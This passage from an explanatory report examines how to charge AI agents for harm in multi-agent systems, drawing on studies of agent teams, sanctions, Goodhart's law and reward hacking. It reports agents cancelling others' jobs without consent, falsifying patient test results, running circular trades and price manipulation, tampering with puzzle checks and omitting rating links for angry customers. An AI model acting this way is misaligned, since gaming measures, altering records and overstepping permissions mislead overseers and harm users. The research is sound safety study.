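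With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will perform on another task.

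Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed sick patients and, when they did discover this, to try to fix it. Averaged across models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The difference fell to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

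This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation. The language model that classified the agents' behaviour had access to each program's performance, which could have influenced its classifications. It did have to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers looked specifically for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable solution combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements.

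Opus 4.1 had similar results in a further test with ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious projects such as evading sanctions. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps on this task.

These solutions help show where a charge should go, though none of them was itself a charge. The safety lead puts into practice the suggestion, made earlier for the faulty price feed, that one named agent should have a duty to report the fault. If a designer penalises each coder only for faults in its own part, no agent has a reason to check whether the parts work together. A designer who instead penalises the safety lead for faults in the whole program must also give it the power to fix them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the other agents can be sensible to stay within their assigned tasks, because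 agents that exceed them can also cause harm.

### One agent for each user or one for everyone

The agents in those teams shared a goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users with competing requests. It compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator serving everyone. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings.

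The table gives results for two Claude models when the team's agents could communicate. For the computing budget and the code queue, it shows the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
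|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

A coordinator counts every user's loss because it serves every user. For a similar reason, the automation tax is smaller for a company that owns several of the competing firms. But people with conflicting interests may not want to share an agent, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces may have no one in charge.

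Some of the teams' problems were externalities that a charge could correct. When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually achieved more value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a ban could reduce the total. Charging an agent for the other user's loss would still allow it to cancel a minor job to make room for an important one.

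A charge would probably not stop other failures. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for one of the GPT models. A charge on each action could make this worse. In the code queue, agents often did not know which changes mattered most. Once the researchers told every agent the order of priority of the changes, teams of Opus 5 agents did about as well as the best teams with a leader.

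With group orders, the user's request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. The researchers repeated failed runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then followed the request 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent in repeats without the check. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3 and 30.3 per cent. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's rate.

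A designer should therefore find out why a team fails before setting a charge. A charge can change an agent's choice if the agent has the information and harms others because doing so benefits its own user. If the agent has not read the message, a simple check takes less work and does not require an estimate of the harm.

### The case for sanctions outside the model

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues build on the DeepMind proposals in *Institutional AI* (2026). They argue that training alone cannot keep groups of agents safe because a model may learn a goal its developers did not intend, it may ignore its safety training when that training conflicts with a goal, and agents that behave well alone may learn to collude when they interact.

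They illustrate the first reason with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. An agent trained on a charge could make a similar mistake. If every crash in training followed a sharp rise in borrowing, the agent might learn to sell less when borrowing rises, but sell freely in a crash with another cause.

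Pierucci and colleagues therefore want rules that continue to apply while agents are working. Their "governance graph" formally maps who may act, what others can observe, which actions incur costs, and how people or agents record and review the evidence. Rewards and sanctions should make following the rules an agent's best choice, whatever it learned in training. A companion paper applies the idea to agents that might collude in a market.

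The argument is strongest for collusion, because each agent can be pursuing exactly the goal its owner set. It is weaker for agents with unintended goals, since a fine deters an agent only if the agent values what it would lose. Pierucci and colleagues discuss the theory that money and other resources are useful for almost any goal, so most capable agents would want to keep them. This gives some reassurance, but by the same reasoning such an agent would also benefit from hiding its conduct from whoever imposes the fines. That is a good reason to treat sanctions as an addition to training, as Pierucci and colleagues do.

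### Changing the reward or billing the owner

These proposals lead to the two routes that Korinek and Balwit described, acting on the AI system directly or on the person who operates it.

| | Changing the reward | Billing the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | The model, during training | The owner, by changing the agent's instructions, permissions or model |
| When it takes effect | After the next round of training | As soon as the owner responds |
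| Compensation for victims | None | Possible |
| Accuracy required | Enough to favour the better action | Enough to justify taking someone's money |
| Can it vary by place? | Only if the model can recognise local conditions | Yes |

A penalty in the reward can use information that exists only in a simulation, such as the exact result of removing one agent, and can teach the model to avoid a harm before anyone suffers it. But a developer may supply one model to thousands of owners, and a sale that is harmless in a large market can be destructive in a small one. A marketplace can set a different fee for each market more easily than a developer can retrain the model.

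Billing an agent's owner does not by itself train the model. If an agent adds bad data to a database today and its owner gets an invoice next month, the agent will do the same tomorrow unless the owner intervenes. If the fees come to 5 per job and a better filter would cost 2, the owner has a reason to install the filter. Quoting the fee in advance could also let the agent weigh it before acting, if the owner has told it to keep costs down. Srinivasan et al. and Paliskara et al. tested instructions, roles and checks rather than fees, so their experiments provide no direct evidence on how language-model agents respond to prices.

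Owners also differ in how much they can afford to lose. An owner with 100 in assets has little more reason to prevent a loss of 1,000 than a loss of 100, because it cannot pay more than 100. Tomašev and colleagues propose insurance with risk-based premiums as one safeguard. If owners had to buy it, they would pay regularly for the risk instead of facing a rare bill they could not pay. The insurer would need a good estimate of that risk. This is hardest to get for systemic harm, because so many claims would arrive at once.

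Combining a training penalty with a transaction fee can charge an agent twice for the same harm. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the agent's owner and does harm of 6 to others. With either a penalty or a fee of 6, the agent still gains 4, so it takes the action, which is the best outcome for the owner and others combined. If the agent has learned to count the harm at full weight (λ = 1) and must also pay the fee, its net reward is 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, so it does not act. To avoid this, a designer could train the agent on its owner's profit after fees and penalise only the harms that no fee covers.

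## How agents can lower the charge without lowering the harm

Every charge is based on an imperfect measure of harm. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, so an agent tends to learn actions whose harm the measure understates. This can happen without any plan to deceive anyone. Offsetting under an impact penalty and collusion against a payment mechanism are two examples.

### Why training finds the errors in a measure

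Suppose the measured harm equals the true harm plus an error. The agent's net reward is then

own reward − λ × measured harm = (own reward − λ × true harm) − λ × error

The part in brackets is what the designer wants the agent to maximise. When the measure understates the harm, the error is negative and the last term is a bonus that grows with λ.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 10 | 11 |
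| True harm | 4 | 15 |
| Measured harm | 4 | 3 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Score at λ = 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Own reward minus true harm | +6 | −4 |

The agent chooses B with or without the charge. Raising λ to 3 doesn't help, because A then scores less than doing nothing while B still scores more. λ must exceed 3.67 to stop the agent choosing B, but the agent gives up A at 2.5. A limit on measured harm has the same weakness, since a limit of 3.5 would allow B and rule out A.

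A measure of harm can be right on average and still understate the harm of the action an agent chooses, because the agent favours actions whose harm is underestimated. Suppose many actions are each worth 10 and do harm of 10, and the measure's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If the agent chooses among 10 actions and picks the one with the lowest measured harm, the measure will understate that action's harm by about 3 on average. With 1,000 actions, it will understate the harm by about 6.5.

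This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how stronger optimisation increasingly selects options for which the measure is badly wrong. This optimisation can be merely useless or do damage, depending on how common very large errors are. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), errors that follow a bell curve produce only a weak version of the law, but if huge errors are common enough, higher scores among the top-scoring options tend to mean worse options. Systemic risk may well be a case of the second kind, since a measure that leaves out collapses is nearly right on most days and enormously wrong on a few.

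It also matters whether the agent can learn where the errors are. Random errors average out over many tries, but an error that always understates the harm of the same action lowers the charge for that action every time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalties based on a measure with random errors, correct 70 or 90 per cent of the time, worked at least as well as penalties based on measures that were equally or more accurate but had systematic errors.

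Systematic errors can be arbitrary. Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* how OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began bringing up goblins and gremlins.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues on when a measure is hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour improves the measured reward but worsens the true one. If an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, every measure is hackable unless it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. If the agent has only a finite list of behaviours, an imperfect but unhackable measure exists under mild conditions. This is an argument for restricting what agents can do, although the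 designer still has to find such a measure.

### Moving harm to something unmeasured

The US Clean Air Act regulates what factories in particular counties release into the air. In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) found that regulated plants increased their water pollution by 105 per cent. In a 2016 draft of the paper, he also found that companies polluted more at their unregulated plants, which offset 57 per cent of the regulated firms' reductions in air pollution. Banks could respond similarly if a regulator taxed only their loans.

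Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose objective covers only some of the things people value, all of which compete for limited resources. If the agent settles on a final state, the valued things left out of its objective all end up at their lowest possible levels.

One of their examples is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. People value the sum of the four levels, but their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system's reward counts only the first two. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total could rise to 20, with all four at 5. But the system keeps going until the levels are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0 (assuming that none can fall below zero). The total is then about 14.1,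 lower than at the start.

The best response is to keep updating the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can benefit if they regularly revise the objective to reflect the current state. This requires somebody to keep checking what the objective omits, which may be hard to measure and omitted for that reason. Each revision also takes effect only after the agent is retrained.

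Using several measures at once can also help. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites work by Ramé and colleagues, who reduced reward hacking in tests by averaging the parameters of several reward models. Combining measures cancels only the errors that differ between them, so if every measure leaves out water pollution, the combined measure will too.

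A stricter designer could base the charge on the highest of several estimates, so that an agent could be undercharged only by finding an action whose harm they all underestimate. This overcharges harmless agents. With five independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 2, the highest is about 2.3 too high on average. An action that gains 10 and does harm of 8 would be charged 10.3 on average, so the agent would not take it.

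### Splitting one activity among several identities

Suppose a market seizes up, at a cost of 120, when sales reach six units. Two agents each sell five units, so each is charged its Shapley value of 60. The owner of one agent then splits its sale among five identities, which sell one unit each. Of all the orders in which the six sellers could act, the other agent's sale triggers the collapse in every one except those where it comes first. Its charge therefore rises to 100, and the five identities pay 20 between them. Their owner saves 40, although the market still seizes up at the same cost.

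*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) reports the same drop, from a half to a sixth, for a voter who splits into five. But splitting can also increase a share. Burnat and Davidson's *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) describes two suppliers whose data is useful only in combination, so each receives half of the payment. If one supplier splits its data between two identities and all three parts are necessary, each of the three identities receives a third, so that supplier gets two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule that pays exact Shapley values can always prevent such gains.

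If the suppliers were instead sharing a charge for harm, the split would raise the owner's total charge, and the owner would do better to present several agents as one. A designer therefore cannot assume that adding identities always lowers the charge or always raises it.

If the designer knows which identities are linked, charging them jointly removes the problem. In the market example, treating the five identities as one agent restores the charge of 60. Burnat and Davidson grouped data that looked like copies or near-copies and calculated Shapley values for the groups. On simulated tasks, suppliers that used duplicates received 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with grouping.

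Grouping suppliers by the similarity of their data can be unfair, because unrelated suppliers may happen to have similar data. It also fails to detect when one owner has split an activity into dissimilar parts. To detect this, the designer needs records of ownership, such as the verified identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

A fee for each identity is simpler. The split in the market example saves 40 and requires four extra identities, so a fee above 10 makes it unprofitable. But owners with good reasons to run many agents would also have to pay the fee.

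If nobody can establish who owns each identity, the designer could charge every seller the full 120. The owner with five identities would then pay 600, while the other agent would pay 120 however its rival divided its sale. But a careful agent could pay for a collapse it had no power to prevent. Agents in large groups also find it hard to learn from shared charges.

### Delaying harm past the scored period

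If each training run lasts 30 days, a harm of 5 on day 29 lowers the agent's reward but a harm of 50 on day 31 does not, so an agent that can choose between them will learn to cause the larger one.

Hedge funds have long had this problem. Managers typically receive 20 per cent of the excess returns they generate, according to *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency* (Young, 2008). They can appear to generate excess returns by taking a small, hidden risk of an enormous loss, and collect their pay before the loss occurs.

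An agent can also lower its charge by changing when it does harm within the scored period. In *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated workers paid income tax at the end of each of ten periods, under schedules with lower rates on higher income. They learned to alternate between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 30 per cent on the first 10 of income and 10 per cent on the rest. A worker who earns 10 in each of two periods pays 6 in tax, and one who earns 20 and then nothing pays 4. A daily cap on the charge for harm would likewise encourage an agent to do all its harm on one day, which could be worse for a system with a breaking point.

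Holding back part of the reward until the consequences are clear may not stop an agent from gaming the charge. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that postponing bonuses and taking them back after losses will not eliminate gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. It is therefore better to inspect what an agent has started when the period ends, and charge it for the expected harm.

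Someone who trains an agent in a simulation can see all of its positions directly, but owners of deployed agents would have to reveal strategies that competitors might copy. In either case, the accuracy of the charge depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

### Influencing the data

Agents often help produce the data that people use to judge them. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a customer service agent that was told to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. They counted it as gaming if the agent left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. Such omissions would make the average rating misleading even if every rating were genuine.

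This was one of eight settings, and the leading models tested all gamed the measure at least some of the time in most of them. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the trained versions gamed their measures 32 to 170 per cent more often. Telling models not to use a particular trick usually reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted older grid worlds for language models. In one, an agent earns a visible reward for tomatoes that appear to be watered, while a hidden score counts those that actually are. GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. One version of Qwen3 scored 5.01 on both. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in several of these worlds, the gap between the two scores widened. The models could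 already find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

Some agents alter the records. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks, with a performance target and rules to follow. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the test results of the other 25 patients in the database, calling the original results data entry errors. Across all the tasks, the rate of serious violations, as judged by a panel of other models, ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. These differences make it hard to generalise about frontier models, and Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game their measures more often.

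*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market from Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, shows what can happen when two agents help each other and the designer then corrects the measure. Two competing roasting companies each had a 30-day target, and the agents running them were told they would be replaced if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra ran one company and various models ran the other. The table shows how many of three runs included "circular" trades, in which the companies sold each other goods at inflated prices.

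| Model running the other company | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one run, the two companies sold each other 30 kg of coffee at about 60 times the market price, and each recorded $30,000 of revenue. Payment was due after 90 days, long after the run ended. Under the profit target, each company kept the goods it bought on its books at the inflated price, so the trades also appeared profitable.

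The researchers then revalued the companies' stock at market prices at the end of each run. Inflated trades became rare, but the two GPT-6 Astra agents began to influence the market price. Near the end of a run, they stopped selling speciality coffee to shops and traded it with each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. A charge based on price falls could have the same weakness, because the agents' own trades help to set the prices.

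Telling both agents that an outside auditor would review every transaction worked better. The inflated trades stopped in all three runs with the revenue target, and average revenue at the first company fell from $34,514 to $17,252. Much of the earlier revenue was fictitious, so the fall overstates the lost business. Net income is a better measure of the financial effect. It went from a gain of $187 to a loss of $2,065 because the agents still had the revenue target and tried to reach it by selling real coffee below cost.

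Auditing every case is expensive, so a designer might check cases at random. If an agent's records understate its harm by 12, its owner saves 12 at λ = 1. If auditors check one case in 20, the penalty has to exceed 240 to make this unprofitable. Some owners could not pay that much, and an agent in training would learn slowly from such a rare penalty. The auditors also need a better measure than the one they are checking, or they will repeat its errors.

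### Avoiding useful work

Doing nothing is often the safest way to avoid a charge. Suppose a medical agent earns a reward of 5 for recommending a treatment that is worth 50 to the patient on average. One patient in ten suffers a side effect that does harm of 60, not counted in the 50, and the agent is charged for that harm. The treatment has an average net benefit of 44, but the agent's average score for recommending it is 5 − 6 = −1, so the agent learns not to recommend it. Or it might learn to recommend the treatment only to healthier patients, who need it least.

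This happens because the charge includes all of the harm to patients, while the reward leaves out most of the benefit. Adding the benefit to the reward corrects the imbalance but gives the agent a second measure it can exploit. Without this correction, the operator may also lose customers to less careful rivals.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a penalty can stop gaming without stopping useful work. Models solved arithmetic puzzles and earned a reward of 1 for passing an automatic check, but they could also pass by tampering with the puzzle or the check. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples from another model, about 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model cheated in 96 per cent of cases.

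They then subtracted a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 whenever the model cheated. Cheating fell below 20 per cent, larger penalties reduced it more, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned a reward of 0.25, compared with nothing for failing. Solving the puzzle earned 1, more than cheating earned under any of the penalties.

Telling the model not to tamper also reduced cheating, but it solved only about 40 per cent of the puzzles when the instruction was mild and none when it was strict. The experiment does not show whether excessive caution was the reason. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, and the model then solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles with almost no cheating.

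This is encouraging evidence for penalties, but the researchers could test for cheating exactly, by checking whether the model had altered the files. Most harms to society have no comparable test.

When the measure of harm is poor, a hard limit on a few dangerous actions may discourage useful work less than a charge on everything would. For example, a trading agent might trade freely up to a fixed number of units a day, with no charge for estimated harm. The limit should apply to something the designer can count directly, such as units traded, because an agent can satisfy a limit on measured harm by exploiting the measure. It should also cover all of an owner's agents together, or the owner could split the trades among them. However, the agent has no reason to avoid any harm it does below the limit, and it must give up every trade above the limit, however useful.
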